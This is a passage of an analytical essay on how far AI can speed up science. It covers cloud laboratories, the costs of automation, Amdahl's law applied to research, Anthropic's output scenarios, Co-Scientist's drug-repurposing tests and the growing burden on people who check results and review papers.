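The reaction took 20 hours, and GPT-5 needed about an hour to analyse the data and design new experiments. But the six rounds took six months, an average of a month each, though the last three took only about three weeks each. Much of the time presumably went on running dozens of plates through shared machines, buying reagents and improving the materials. The robots greatly increased the number of experiments in each round but did much less to increase the number of rounds.

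### What the laboratories can do in late 2026, and for whom

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) calls Ginkgo's facility a cloud laboratory, an automated wet lab that people operate remotely through software. Ginkgo opened this service to outside scientists in March 2026, with prices from $39 a run. According to Ginkgo Bioworks (2026), by August its Boston laboratory, Nebula, had more than 100 robots and the company was adding new protocols every week. Michigan Public's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026) describes projects at Nebula on microbes for better fertiliser and proteins that help make snow. In October, Araceli Biosciences (2026) announced that Nebula would get one of its cell-imaging instruments.

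Some companies want automated laboratories on their own premises. The drug company Novo, which had previously paid Ginkgo for research, is buying one for a new site in Massachusetts, according to Chowdhry's *Ginkgo Bioworks To Build Autonomous Lab At Novo's New U.S. R&D Site*.

Automated laboratories can still do only a limited range of work. Experts interviewed for NTI's spring report called cloud laboratories largely "monomodular", because they automate particular workflows and can't switch between tasks as a researcher does. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes some laboratories that connect many instruments but can make only a narrow range of movements, and others with dexterous robots that are difficult to connect to an AI agent.

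Nobody seems to have counted the scientists who use these laboratories, but the available figures are small. One of Ginkgo's new services, which tests how the body would handle a candidate drug, signed up 17 customers in its first six weeks. SelectScience's *Survey highlights growing role of AI in modern life science laboratories* (2026) describes a January 2026 survey of 113 life scientists by the software company Cenevo. In it, 5%, or about six people, said their laboratories used AI agents in full production, though such agents do not necessarily control robots. Ginkgo, which sells automated laboratories, says in *What is an autonomous lab?* that people still did the overwhelming majority of experimental work by hand in 2025, and there is little reason to doubt it.

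### The coconut problem

In a blog post about laboratory automation, Andrew Carroll recalls cycling to a supermarket in the first year of a PhD to buy a fresh coconut. The experiment was meant to show how plant cells rebuild their walls, and coconut water contains substances that help the cells recover. Scientists haven't identified all of these substances, and processed coconut water doesn't work, so Carroll cracked the coconut in the laboratory and filtered the water.

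Carroll expects robots to take over assays (standard laboratory tests) one at a time, starting with those that people run on an enormous scale. The great majority of tasks are rare and fiddly, and Carroll thinks they will have to wait until robots can do skilled manual work in general, such as plumbing. Until then, automating the common tasks would mostly shift people to the rare ones. If a machine had done all the gene cloning in Carroll's PhD, the time saved would have gone into microscopy.

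Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose that automating a procedure costs *D*, and that one run costs *h* by hand and *m* by machine. Automation pays only if the number of runs *n* satisfies

$$n>\frac{D}{h-m}$$

If programming and testing cost $150,000 and each run saves $30, the laboratory needs 5,000 runs to break even. A company that screens drugs might do that many in a month, but a doctoral student might do the experiment only 20 times in total.

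### Experiments redesigned for machines

The best reply to Carroll is that scientists could avoid steps that are awkward for robots, such as cracking a coconut, by choosing other experiments that answer the same question. Smith and colleagues expect automated laboratories to replace more and more traditional laboratory work within a few years, and their own project is a good example of this kind of redesign. Biologists normally make a protein by putting DNA into cells and waiting for the cells to grow. The project used a cell-free method, which removes a wait that faster robots could not have shortened.

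The recipes also changed to suit the machines. Oxygen is scarce in the tiny wells that robots use, and most mixtures make much less protein there than in a test tube. One of the new recipes made about 0.72 grams per litre in the wells, nearly three times the estimate for the benchmark. But it made 3.04 grams per litre in a test tube, so adapting the experiment to the robots still reduced the yield.

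Redesign works when the scientist wants a product and doesn't mind how it is made. Carroll wanted to know how a living plant cell rebuilds its wall, which can't be studied in a cell-free mixture because it has no walls. Ecologists and people who study animal behaviour are usually in the same position. Redesign will therefore probably go furthest in protein production, drug screening and some chemistry.

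Scientists might also change their questions to suit the machines. Carroll thinks projects that produce large datasets already get money more easily than small, unusual ones, and that automation will strengthen this preference by making the large projects more attractive. The share of experiments that are automated could then grow even if robots never learned the rare tasks, because fewer people would be doing those tasks.

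Another reply is that AI could make *D* much smaller. *LabApprentice* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) connected a coding agent to a single robot arm and a bench of ordinary instruments. The agent set a hot plate by turning its knob and reading the display through a camera. It wrote its own programs, checked each step with the instruments and saved what worked for the next session. Pouring a set weight of liquid took 21 minutes and $8.79 of AI use the first time, and under 9 minutes and $2.30 the third time.

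The agent then combined the saved programs to make an electrically conductive gel, a four-hour job. One of its two gels matched the conductivity of a gel made by hand, and the other was about 58% more conductive, which is still within the published range. A person stood by to refill containers, swap vessels and change cables.

These results weaken Carroll's argument but don't refute it. If an agent cut the set-up cost from $150,000 to $1,500, the break-even point would fall from 5,000 runs to 50, and automation would be worthwhile for many more experiments. But the robot also has to be cheaper than a person for each run, and a person can pour a measured amount of liquid in about a minute. The kinds of operation in the five test tasks make up 55% to 63% of the steps in three collections of published protocols, but the robot could do a much smaller share of whole experiments, because one impossible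 step is enough to stop a protocol. Xu and colleagues also cite a project in which AI agents planned work for an automated chemistry laboratory, and experts judged only about a quarter of the 607 protocols executable.

*Self-Building Labs*, by Bai, Zhao and colleagues, describes agents that develop new robot skills in simulation and then refine them on real equipment. After researchers set the goal and approved the plan, the system made quantum dots, tiny light-emitting crystals, in a process with 19 robotic stages. *Vision-Language Agents for Active Perception in Optics Laboratories* (2026) cites robots that assembled a small laser cavity and realigned it after a disturbance. That task is very different from a mass-produced assay, but it required a platform built specially for optics. Carroll will probably be right about the order of automation for some years, but it may not have to wait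 for robot plumbers.

### Why a laboratory doesn't spread like a program

Ginkgo is building a $47 million laboratory with 97 instruments for the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre. That is about $485,000 per instrument, and the laboratory is due to open by 2030. By comparison, a programmer could install Copilot in a few minutes for $10 a month.

A laboratory also costs money while it stands idle. If *F* is the fixed cost per year, *N* the number of runs it could do in a year, *u* the share of that capacity in use and *r* the cost of materials for one run, the cost per run is

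$$c=\frac{F}{Nu}+r$$

Suppose that the $47 million laboratory lasts ten years, that maintenance and staff cost another $4.7 million a year, and that it could do 100,000 runs a year. Excluding materials, each run would cost about $118 at 80% of capacity and $940 at 10%. The numbers for lifetime, upkeep and capacity are only illustrations, but with other numbers the cost per run would still rise as the laboratory was used less. A single university department would struggle to keep the machines busy, but a cloud laboratory can do so by pooling work from many customers.

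However, it is hard for an automated laboratory to be both cheap and fast, because keeping machines busy spreads their cost over more experiments but also creates queues. In the simplest model of a queue, with one machine and jobs that arrive at random, the average wait is *u*/(1 − *u*) times the average length of a job, where *u* is the fraction of time the machine is in use. The average wait is one job's length if the machine is in use half the time, and nine times that if it is in use 90% of the time. During busy periods at Ginkgo, some of GPT-5's plates stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours instead of 20.

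Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, argues that automation shifts research spending from 95% overhead, such as people, space and equipment, to 90% reagents (Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*). That may become true of routine tests in a fully used laboratory, but it can hardly have been true of the protein project. At the benchmark recipe's price, the ingredients for 580 plates would cost roughly $7,500 (about $13 a plate), plus the plates and pipette tips. The early mixtures may have cost more, but the time of the paper's 52 authors must have cost far more than the materials. Ginkgo's accounts don't yet support Kelly's claim either. In the second quarter of 2026 its revenue was $20 million and its operating expenses were $79 million, though much of that spending was on research and development.

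Software experiments are easier to scale up than laboratory experiments. *La Agente Óptima (2026)* describes an AI agent that ran an optimisation campaign on a computer in 80 minutes for $11.44, nearly all of it the cost of the agent. Running ten such campaigns at once takes ten times the computing power, which a cloud provider can supply within minutes. Running ten times as many protein experiments would take more robots, reagents and people to load them.

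Experimental results can be copied like software. Smith and colleagues published their best recipes, and any laboratory can now mix them by hand.

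## How much a slow experimental step limits the whole project

Ginkgo's robots could test thousands of mixtures in one round, but each round still took weeks. How much a wait like that limits a project depends on its share of the project's total time, a relationship described by Amdahl's law. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, argued in 1967 that adding processors speeds up only the parts of a program that can run at the same time.

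### Amdahl's law

$$\text{speed-up}=\frac{1}{(1-p)+\dfrac{p}{s}}$$

Here *p* is the share of the project's original time that goes into work AI can speed up, and *s* is how many times faster that work becomes. The rest of the project, 1 − *p*, takes as long as before. The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another and that the scientist does the same project in the same way.

Suppose a biologist's project takes 100 days, 50 at a desk and 50 on experiments, so *p* is 0.5. If AI makes the desk work ten times faster, that work takes 5 days and the whole project takes 55, which is 1.8 times faster. An economist with a 100-day project might need only 5 days to run an experiment and spend the other 95 at a desk. With the same tool, the desk work takes 9.5 days and the whole project takes 14.5, which is 6.9 times faster. The table repeats the calculation for weaker and stronger tools.

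| Speed of desk work | Biologist: 50 days of experiments | Economist: 5 days of experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times faster | 75 days (1.3 times faster) | 52.5 days (1.9 times faster) |
| 10 times faster | 55 days (1.8) | 14.5 days (6.9) |
| 100 times faster | 50.5 days (2.0) | 6 days (16.8) |
| Instant | 50 days (2.0) | 5 days (20) |

The biologist gets half of the possible benefit from a tool that doubles the speed of desk work, and almost all of it from one that makes desk work ten times as fast. The economist keeps gaining as the tools improve further. The economist's speed-up is about 1.4 times the biologist's with the tool that doubles desk speed, and ten times the biologist's if desk work becomes instant. Fields that speed up by fairly similar amounts with mediocre tools could therefore differ greatly once the tools are much better.

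The estimate of *p* matters a lot. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman supposes that reading the literature and generating hypotheses take 5% of a project's timeline, so making them 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5%. Blekhman also counts peer review as a delay, since revisions can take years and finding willing reviewers can take months. The arithmetic is right, but 5% looks too low for the tools of late 2026, which also analyse data and draft papers. By SciNet's estimates, those two tasks take about 44% of research time.

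### When one step can partly replace another

Scientists would probably change a project once part of it became cheap. The biologist might search public datasets before growing any cells, or analyse each experiment more carefully and need fewer of them. How far this can go depends on the elasticity of substitution, which Demirer and colleagues put at 0.25 for code and the human work that follows it. If scientists divide their time between the steps in the best possible way, the elasticity, written σ, extends Amdahl's law like this:

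$$\text{speed-up}=\left[(1-p)+p\,s^{\,\sigma-1}\right]^{\frac{1}{\sigma-1}}$$

When σ is zero, the project needs a fixed mix of steps and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. For the biologist whose desk work becomes ten times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1.8 at σ = 0, 2.0 at 0.25 and 2.3 at 0.5. The factor approaches 3.2 as σ approaches 1, so some substitution helps but leaves the project far from ten times faster.

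Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the same idea to the whole American economy. They assume an elasticity below 1, which makes every task a "weak link". If all tasks except one had infinite output, total output would equal only that of the remaining task. They find that automation has mattered mainly because it moves work from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. If firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth in private business up to 2023 would not have happened.

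They then simulate a future in which automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth speeds up but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth becomes explosive around 2060, but only after machines have taken over the last weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, similarly expects the large gains only once the vast majority of weak links are gone.

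These numbers are speculative. Jones and Tonetti call the draft preliminary, and they identified which tasks firms had automated by asking ChatGPT, which they call "heroic". A laboratory also has far fewer tasks than an economy, so one new instrument might remove the step that limits it most. The same mechanism still applies in a laboratory, because a biologist can't get a result without cells, however much analysis is available.

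Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in a book chapter that is also titled *AI in Science*, build a model of research itself. They divide it into four stages, which are generating questions, ideas and designs, and testing them. New knowledge in a period is then

$$\dot A=\omega A S,\qquad \omega=\alpha\,\beta\,\gamma\,\delta$$

where *A* is existing knowledge, *S* is the number of scientists, and ω is how productive they are. The four factors of ω stand for productivity in the four stages. A team that is hopeless at testing produces almost nothing, however good its ideas are.

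But because the factors multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the total, which makes this model more optimistic than Amdahl's law. Amdahl's law concerns how long a step takes, whereas a better design raises γ by making each experiment more productive, even if the experiment takes just as long. Agrawal and colleagues think AI has helped most with design so far, but that experiments and clinical trials may keep the overall gain small for a long time. They also assume that human judgement remains necessary, especially where data are scarce.

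AI companies' leaders expect a much larger speed-up. Agrawal and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who predicted in 2024 that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. By Amdahl's law, this tenfold speed-up is possible only if the steps AI can't shorten make up less than a tenth of the original time. Suppose a drug spends five years in the laboratory and then the average ten and a half years in trials and regulatory review. If AI made the laboratory stage instant, drug development would be only about 1.5 times faster. Amodei's prediction therefore depends on changing the trials too, or on making far fewer of them fail.

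### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's November 2026 report on scientists' use of Claude estimates how much AI could raise research output, assuming a fixed research budget. According to *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서*, the report presents the results as scenarios that follow from its assumptions, not as forecasts.

If everyone in a field used AI with its present capabilities, it could take over between 27% and 52% of research hours, depending on the field, with a median of 38%. According to 新智元, these estimates come from a survey that sorted AI's involvement in a task into five levels, from none to full automation. The team counted these as AI taking over 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the human hours, and assigned a level to each research task based on how well AI could do it.

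In the model, a researcher costs $95 an hour and an AI agent costs $30. The agent needs 0.2 hours to save one human hour, so $6 of AI replaces $95 of labour. The table shows output for the same budget, as a multiple of output without AI.

| Scenario | Fields with little physical work | Laboratory and medical fields |
|---|---|---|
| Present capabilities, used by everyone | Statistics 2.02, computer science 1.96, the arts 1.35 | Chemistry 1.41 |
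| AI does 75% of non-physical work | Computer science about 8, statistics 7, economics 6 | Laboratory and medical fields 2 to 3 |
| AI does all non-physical work | 15 to 16 | Biology, chemistry and materials science 3 to 4 |

Physical work accounts for much of the gap, taking up 38% to 41% of research hours in agriculture, biomedicine, chemistry and materials science, compared with about 4% in most other fields. The arts do badly in the first scenario because AI is still poor at interpretation.

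The median time saving of 38% applies to research tasks, which fill only about 37% of the average researcher's time, so it amounts to about 14% of the week, or 0.7 days. 新智元 puts it at nearly two days of a five-day week, which would be true of someone who did nothing but research. AI might also save time on other duties, but the scenarios do not include them.

### How the scenarios compare with the formula

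Replacing $95 with $6 makes the automated work about 15.8 times cheaper, which can serve as *s* in Amdahl's law. Since the budget is fixed, *p* is now a share of cost instead of a share of days. The formula gives 1.34 with *p* at 27%, the lowest figure for any field, and 1.95 with *p* at 52%, the highest. These are close to Anthropic's results for present capabilities, which run from 1.35 to 2.02.

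The results for full automation are harder to reproduce. A field with no physical work would gain the full 15.8, so the headline figure of 16 is the ratio of two prices, and it would double if the price of AI halved. But a field with 4% physical work would gain only 9.9 by the formula, and to reach 15, physical work could take up no more than about 0.4% of its hours. This is believable for statistics, but less so for psychology, which 新智元 also lists among the fields that gain 15 to 16 times, because many psychologists run experiments with people in person.

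For a laboratory field with 40% physical work, the formula gives about 2.3, well below the 3 to 4 that Anthropic reports. The extended formula matches the reported range if the elasticity is between roughly 0.4 and 0.7. Scientists can therefore probably make up for scarce bench time by doing more of the work that has become cheap, such as simulation. If a chemist can't do that, because the question is whether a particular compound forms in a flask, 2.3 is the better estimate. Halving the price of AI again would raise it only to about 2.4.

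The middle scenario is the oddest because computer science gains about eightfold, which requires AI to do about 93% of the hours. If AI did exactly 75% of the work in every task, output could rise at most fourfold, even if AI were free. Perhaps 75% is a minimum for each task and AI does much more of some tasks.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) notes that the model also does not fully count the cost of equipment and materials, or the quality of the hypotheses. If equipment and materials take a quarter of a laboratory's budget and AI saves none of it, the laboratory's gain from full automation falls from 2.3 to about 1.7. The same problem affects AI research, where computing time can cost more than the researchers.

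Even the modest first scenario assumes much larger gains than anyone has measured. In the randomised trial of Claude Code, social scientists started 14% more projects but did not clearly finish more papers. Many of them didn't use the tool regularly, whereas the scenario assumes that everyone does and that the saved money pays for more research. The 528 researchers in Anthropic's survey were mostly life and health scientists who already knew AI well, according to Radar Digital, and such people tend to overestimate what AI saves them. A doubling in statistics is best understood as what the field might achieve once it has reorganised its work around the tools of 2026.

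### What research needs besides reasoning

The third scenario assumes that AI could eventually do every non-physical hour of work. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, co-founders of Mechanize, which builds simulated work for training AI agents, argued in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that most research jobs need more than abstract reasoning. Researchers also operate software and instruments, coordinate with colleagues, keep projects going for months and handle physical objects. An AI system that could do all of this could do most other jobs too, so Erdil and Barnett don't expect AI to automate research long before the rest of the economy.

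When nearly everything else is automated, even a small share of work that AI can't do greatly limits the total gain. If a statistician spends 10% of research time on conversations that AI can't replace, the formula cuts the possible gain from a factor of 15.8 to 6.4. The time it takes to ask a hospital for its data or persuade a co-author is hardly noticeable today because other work takes so much longer.

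The argument is strongest for laboratory science, where roughly two-fifths of the hours go to physical work. For research on a computer, it looks weaker than it did a year or two ago, because agents now operate software for hours at a time. In biology and biomedicine, 73.3% of sessions in Claude Science showed high autonomy, compared with 23.7% in ordinary Claude. Anthropic estimates that an average session did work that would take a person 10.3 hours. But a scientist chose each of these tasks, and running a whole project also means deciding which tasks to do. About 40% of the researchers in Anthropic's survey expect AI to carry out entire projects independently by 2030, and 16% think it never will.

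### Hours of labour and elapsed time

Anthropic's model counts hours of labour, but a patient who needs a drug cares about elapsed time, the number of days between the start of a project and its result. The same tool can affect the two very differently.

The experiment on kidney cancer cells takes about two months, but the biologist works on it for only part of that time. Suppose it takes 60 days, including 12 days of labour, 6 of them at a desk. If the desk work becomes ten times faster, the labour falls to 6.6 days, which is 1.8 times faster. The experiment takes at best 54.6 days, which is 1.1 times faster. The share that speeds up, *p* in Amdahl's law, is 50% of the labour and 10% of the elapsed time. If the biologist already did the desk work while the cells were growing, the experiment gets no shorter.

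The biologist could use the free time to run more experiments. If she ran 1.8 times as many per year and each took almost as long as before, about 1.7 times as many would be under way at any moment. The laboratory would need more incubator space, more reagents and more time on shared instruments. If it can't get them, the extra ideas have to wait. This would explain why the scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues can save nearly seven hours a week and still report a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

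Saving labour is enough to speed up a field whose projects are independent. Ten laboratories that each test a different gene will publish more per year if each can run more tests at once, even though no single test is quicker. Saving labour helps much less when each result determines the next experiment. Five 60-day experiments run in sequence take 300 days, or 273 with the faster desk work. Hiring more biologists or giving them better agents does not let the fifth experiment start before the fourth has finished.

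Drug development is mostly a chain of this kind, since a company needs the Phase II results before it can design a sensible Phase III trial. A company with cheaper desk work might run more drugs through the chain in parallel, though it would have to find more patients, and each drug would still take about as long to reach the market.

### Doing fewer experiments

The main reply to this argument is that AI could reduce the number of experiments. Amdahl's law treats the experimental part as fixed, but a lot of laboratory work is search, in which scientists test many candidates, most of which fail. If each test succeeds independently with probability *h*, the expected number of tests until the first success is 1/*h*. Raising *h* from 2% to 6% cuts the expected number from 50 to about 17.

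The biologist's 50 days of experiments might have been 50 such tests, one a day. With the higher hit rate and a tenfold faster desk, the project takes 17 days of tests and 5 of desk work. That is about 22 days, or 4.6 times faster, compared with 1.8 times from faster desk work alone. Letting *r* be the factor by which the hit rate improves, the formula becomes

$$\text{speed-up}=\frac{1}{\dfrac{1-p}{r}+\dfrac{p}{s}}$$

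A higher hit rate therefore shortens the step that limits the whole project. It also reduces the number of tests needed in unlucky cases. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, the biologist would have to plan for 149 tests at a hit rate of 2% and 49 at 6%.

A higher hit rate saves time only when tests happen one after another. If a robot can run 50 tests on one plate, running only 17 saves reagents but no days. A laboratory with good automation may gain less time from choosing tests better than one where a student does each test by hand, though it could use the spare wells to try harder problems. A higher hit rate also doesn't speed up experiments that aren't a search, such as an ecologist's field season, or repeats of a finished experiment to confirm the result.

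The best evidence for higher hit rates comes from protein design, where Claude's designs worked a little over twice as often as usual in Anthropic's test. That cuts the expected number of tests from between 7 and 10 to between 3 and 5. The improvement is smaller than the threefold rise in the example, and the usual rate comes from other people's projects rather than a control group working on the same 15 targets. Protein design also suits AI unusually well because it has a public archive of measured structures. In drug discovery and genomics, the agents in *LabBench* rarely chose the right next experiment.

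For a few months there seemed to be much stronger evidence. In November 2024 an economics doctoral student at MIT posted a paper about more than a thousand scientists at a large American company's research laboratory. The company had supposedly given them, in random order, an AI tool for proposing new materials. The paper reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product prototypes. Leading economists praised it, and newspapers and other researchers cited it widely. It was the kind of study the question needs, with random assignment, real laboratories and outcomes closer to finished products than a count of papers.

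In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT disowned the paper, saying it had no confidence in the origin or reliability of the data or in the truth of the findings, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. The student had already left MIT. The 44% figure is therefore not usable as evidence, though many reports and presentations still contain it. Such tools may still help materials scientists, but the claim that they do has lost its most impressive support.

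*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 80% to 90% of drugs discovered with AI had passed Phase I, well above the historical average. About 40% had passed Phase II, the first real test of whether a drug works, which the paper considered comparable to past results. The number of drugs was small, especially in Phase II. So far, AI seems to have helped chemists make safer molecules without making them much better at choosing what a drug should do in the body.

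Better drugs could also make the trials smaller. In the 2024 essay that contained the tenfold prediction, Amodei argues that trials are slow partly because many drugs barely work. The statistics support this, because the number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect. If a drug with a modest effect needs 1,000 patients, one with twice the effect needs about 250, and doctors can recruit them much sooner. The follow-up is harder to shorten. Researchers sometimes stop a trial early when the benefit is overwhelming, or measure an earlier sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, but then they learn less about survival and about side effects that take years to develop.

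## How results are checked when AI produces more of them

A better hypothesis saves experiments only if scientists can tell it apart from a worse one. Programmers can often check code with a test, which compares what a program does with what its author wanted it to do. Science has no general equivalent, because nobody knows the answer to an open question in advance. Scientists have to run an experiment, reanalyse the data behind a published claim, or rely on referees, the scientists who review a paper before a journal accepts it.

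Each of these checks can now take far more work than producing the claim. Robin's developers estimated that the system, which proposed drugs for an eye disease, cut the time needed to produce a lab-ready proposal from more than 300 hours to less than two, according to AACR's *Eye on AI*. If the laboratory work then takes 200 hours, testing has gone from 40% of the total time to 99%.

The main exceptions are mathematics and the search for better algorithms. As Zitnik notes, a computer can often score a candidate solution in these fields as soon as a model produces it, at almost no cost. Researchers can therefore generate a huge number of candidates, most of them useless, and keep the best. This approach has led to progress on problems that had been open for decades.

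### From 2,300 drugs to three

The developers of Google's Co-Scientist have tested some of its hypotheses in a wet lab. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes the system as a group of AI agents that suggest hypotheses, search the literature for objections and hold a tournament in which hypotheses gain or lose points, as chess players do. The team gave the system a list of 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer and asked which drugs might have a new use. The team chose acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, for the laboratory tests.

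Oncologists first screened the 30 top-ranked candidates and picked five, favouring drugs that act on several of the processes behind relapse. The paper reports no tests of the other 25, so it can't show how much the screening helped.

The team then treated leukaemia cells with different doses of each drug. Three of the five (binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin) reduced the cells' viability. Binimetinib did so at very low doses in three of the four leukaemia cell lines, and non-leukaemia cells tolerated much higher doses.

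With only five drugs tested and three successes, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 15% to 95%. The team also had no comparison group of drugs that oncologists had chosen without Co-Scientist. Binimetinib was already a melanoma treatment, so its effect on another cancer is not very surprising.

A second round was harder because the team asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Experts chose three from the system's list, and one, KIRA6, clearly worked. The table shows how much KIRA6 it took to affect the cells.

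| Cell line | Concentration that halves viability (nanomolar) | Compared with the non-leukaemia cells |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 | 18 times lower |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 | 1.25 times lower |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 | 4.8 times higher |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 | 9.7 times higher |
| TK6 (not leukaemia) | 180 | |

In two of the four leukaemia lines, a dose strong enough to stop the cancer would do more damage to the other cells. KIRA6 might suit patients whose disease resembles KG-1a, but someone would have to identify them.

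The team ran each of these experiments three times, which guards against chance variation but not against peculiarities of the cell lines or the laboratory. The next step is replication by another group, which would have to buy the drugs, grow the same cells and repeat the experiments, and then test the drugs in animals and people.

In an earlier Phase II trial, binimetinib alone had done little for heavily treated patients whose leukaemia had certain mutations. Co-Scientist suggested giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead. That could be right, but it is a new hypothesis and would need a new trial.

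Valli, Gruszka and Alcalay (2020), in *Has Drug Repurposing Fulfilled Its Promise in Acute Myeloid Leukaemia?*, found that several existing drugs had looked promising in the laboratory, but that no drug from outside cancer medicine had become part of standard treatment for the disease. Cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug, is the only one of Co-Scientist's three drugs that comes from outside cancer medicine. Its maker, Bayer, withdrew it in 2001 after patients died of muscle breakdown.

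Another test of Co-Scientist used a problem that researchers had already solved. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how certain genetic elements that carry antibiotic resistance spread between species of bacteria. Before they published, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, and within two days it returned five explanations, with the correct one ranked first. This is impressive evidence that the system can produce good ideas. But much of that decade went into experiments showing that the idea was true, and without them Penadés would not have known which of the five plausible explanations was correct.

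### More ideas than anyone can test

In Codreanu and colleagues' survey, which also found a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, 89% of those who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter, Codreanu told Hall. A scientist who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking is still more than five hours ahead, so checking at a desk doesn't cancel the gain.

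The survey may understate how much time checking takes in laboratory fields, depending on what people counted as checking. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that a mathematician checks a proof, but that in physical fields checking the model's output means running the experiment. Scientists in health and the life sciences reported spending the largest share of their saved time on checking.

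A growing backlog is bad news only if it contains ideas worth testing, and the survey did not measure their quality. Codreanu suspects that many are plausible. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, warn that a flood of hypotheses could even hold science back without reliable ways to verify them at scale. Some arithmetic shows how. Suppose that a share *h* of all ideas is right, and that experts who screen them pass a share *s* of the right ones and *f* of the wrong ones. Then

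$$\text{share of tested ideas that are right}=\frac{s\,h}{s\,h+f\,(1-h)}$$

If one idea in ten is right, and experts approve 80% of the right ideas and 20% of the wrong ones for testing, about 31% of the tested ideas are right. A laboratory that can run five tests would expect one or two successes. If AI adds so many weak ideas that only one in 50 is right, the share falls to 7.5%, and the same five tests would probably produce no successes. To restore the 31% share, the experts would have to reject 96% of the wrong ideas instead of 80%.

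The calculation reverses if AI's ideas are better than the scientists' own. Gary Peltz at Stanford, who studies liver scarring, picked two existing drugs that might treat it, and Co-Scientist picked three. Neither of Peltz's drugs worked on human liver cells, while two of Co-Scientist's did. Five drugs are too few to show whose ideas are better, but larger comparisons of this kind would be very useful.

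Peltz's story comes from Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers. It argues that AI agents have made conjectures easy to produce while refuting them remains slow and costly, and that this gap is widening in most disciplines. Even mathematicians, who can sometimes have a computer check a proof, may suffer what one of the researchers calls "proof indigestion".

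Google DeepMind wants governments to pay for more shared laboratories and to open existing ones to people with hypotheses to test. It has built a wet lab at the Francis Crick Institute in London, and it funds outside scientists to test ideas that agents helped to produce. Because the company sells these agents, it has an interest in attributing delays to a shortage of laboratories rather than to its products. The scientists in the survey describe much the same problem, although Google ran that survey.

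### What scientists want to check themselves

In November 2026 Ai2, a non-profit AI research institute in Seattle, published *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 American scientists about what they would hand over to agents. The scientists welcomed help with large datasets, code and paperwork. Several checked AI's answers against the original publications. They worried about confident answers with subtle mistakes, and about tools that retrieve only studies that support a favoured idea.

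That last worry takes longer to address. A scientist can check a cited claim in minutes by opening the paper, but the only sure way to find out what an agent left out is to repeat the search. The scientists also wanted to know whether an agent had followed the method they asked for and which files it had opened.

The scientists disagreed about which tasks to keep for themselves. According to EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents*, one biologist would not use AI to generate research ideas, while an anthropologist was open to automating routine descriptions of methods and results. Some welcomed AI comments on their own manuscripts but had doubts about using AI on other people's unpublished work, which is confidential. An early-career biologist limited their own AI use while learning skills to teach to future students. Learning these skills also matters for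 checking results, because someone who has never done an analysis by hand will find it harder to spot a bad one.

Ai2 drew the interviewees from a network it had built through earlier surveys and calls the study exploratory, so it can't show how common these views are. Two other findings suggest that effective checking depends on expertise. Liao and colleagues found that, within the same kind of task, scientists were more likely to question or correct ChatGPT when the request needed more scientific expertise. When Ai2 worked with researchers from Providence, an American health system, its AutoDiscovery tool produced hypotheses that looked statistically surprising but made little medical sense until specialists got involved.

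### The load on referees

Referees are mostly unpaid volunteers, and they face the same imbalance. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, received 15,671 submissions to its main programme in 2024 and 21,575 in 2025, a rise of 38%. AI conferences are an extreme case because the field is growing so fast, but *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi et al., 2025) found a similar pattern on three websites where scientists of many disciplines post papers before peer review. Scientists whose writing showed signs of AI use posted about a third more papers on one site and over 50% more on the other two.

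Some of that difference is probably selection, since the randomised trial of Claude Code found no clear increase in papers. If the increase is real, the extra reviewing falls on the same people who write the papers. If each author writes two papers a year alone and every paper needs three reviews, the field needs six reviews per author each year. With 50% more papers, it needs nine. Software companies had the same problem when agents multiplied the number of proposed changes, but they could order employees to review more or buy AI reviewers, whereas journals have to ask researchers to review.

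Google DeepMind notes that referees can also no longer use good writing to tell strong proposals from weak ones, because AI can polish either. The UK's Medical Research Council has brought back interviews for shortlisted grant applicants. Interviews are harder to delegate to an AI agent, but they cost more, and putting more weight on people and their track records could favour established scientists.

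Some referees have responded by using AI themselves. Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, scanned about 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, another AI conference. It judged that 21% of the reviews and 1% of the papers were written entirely by AI. Such detectors make mistakes, and referees at an AI conference are unusually likely to use AI.

### More papers on a narrower range of topics

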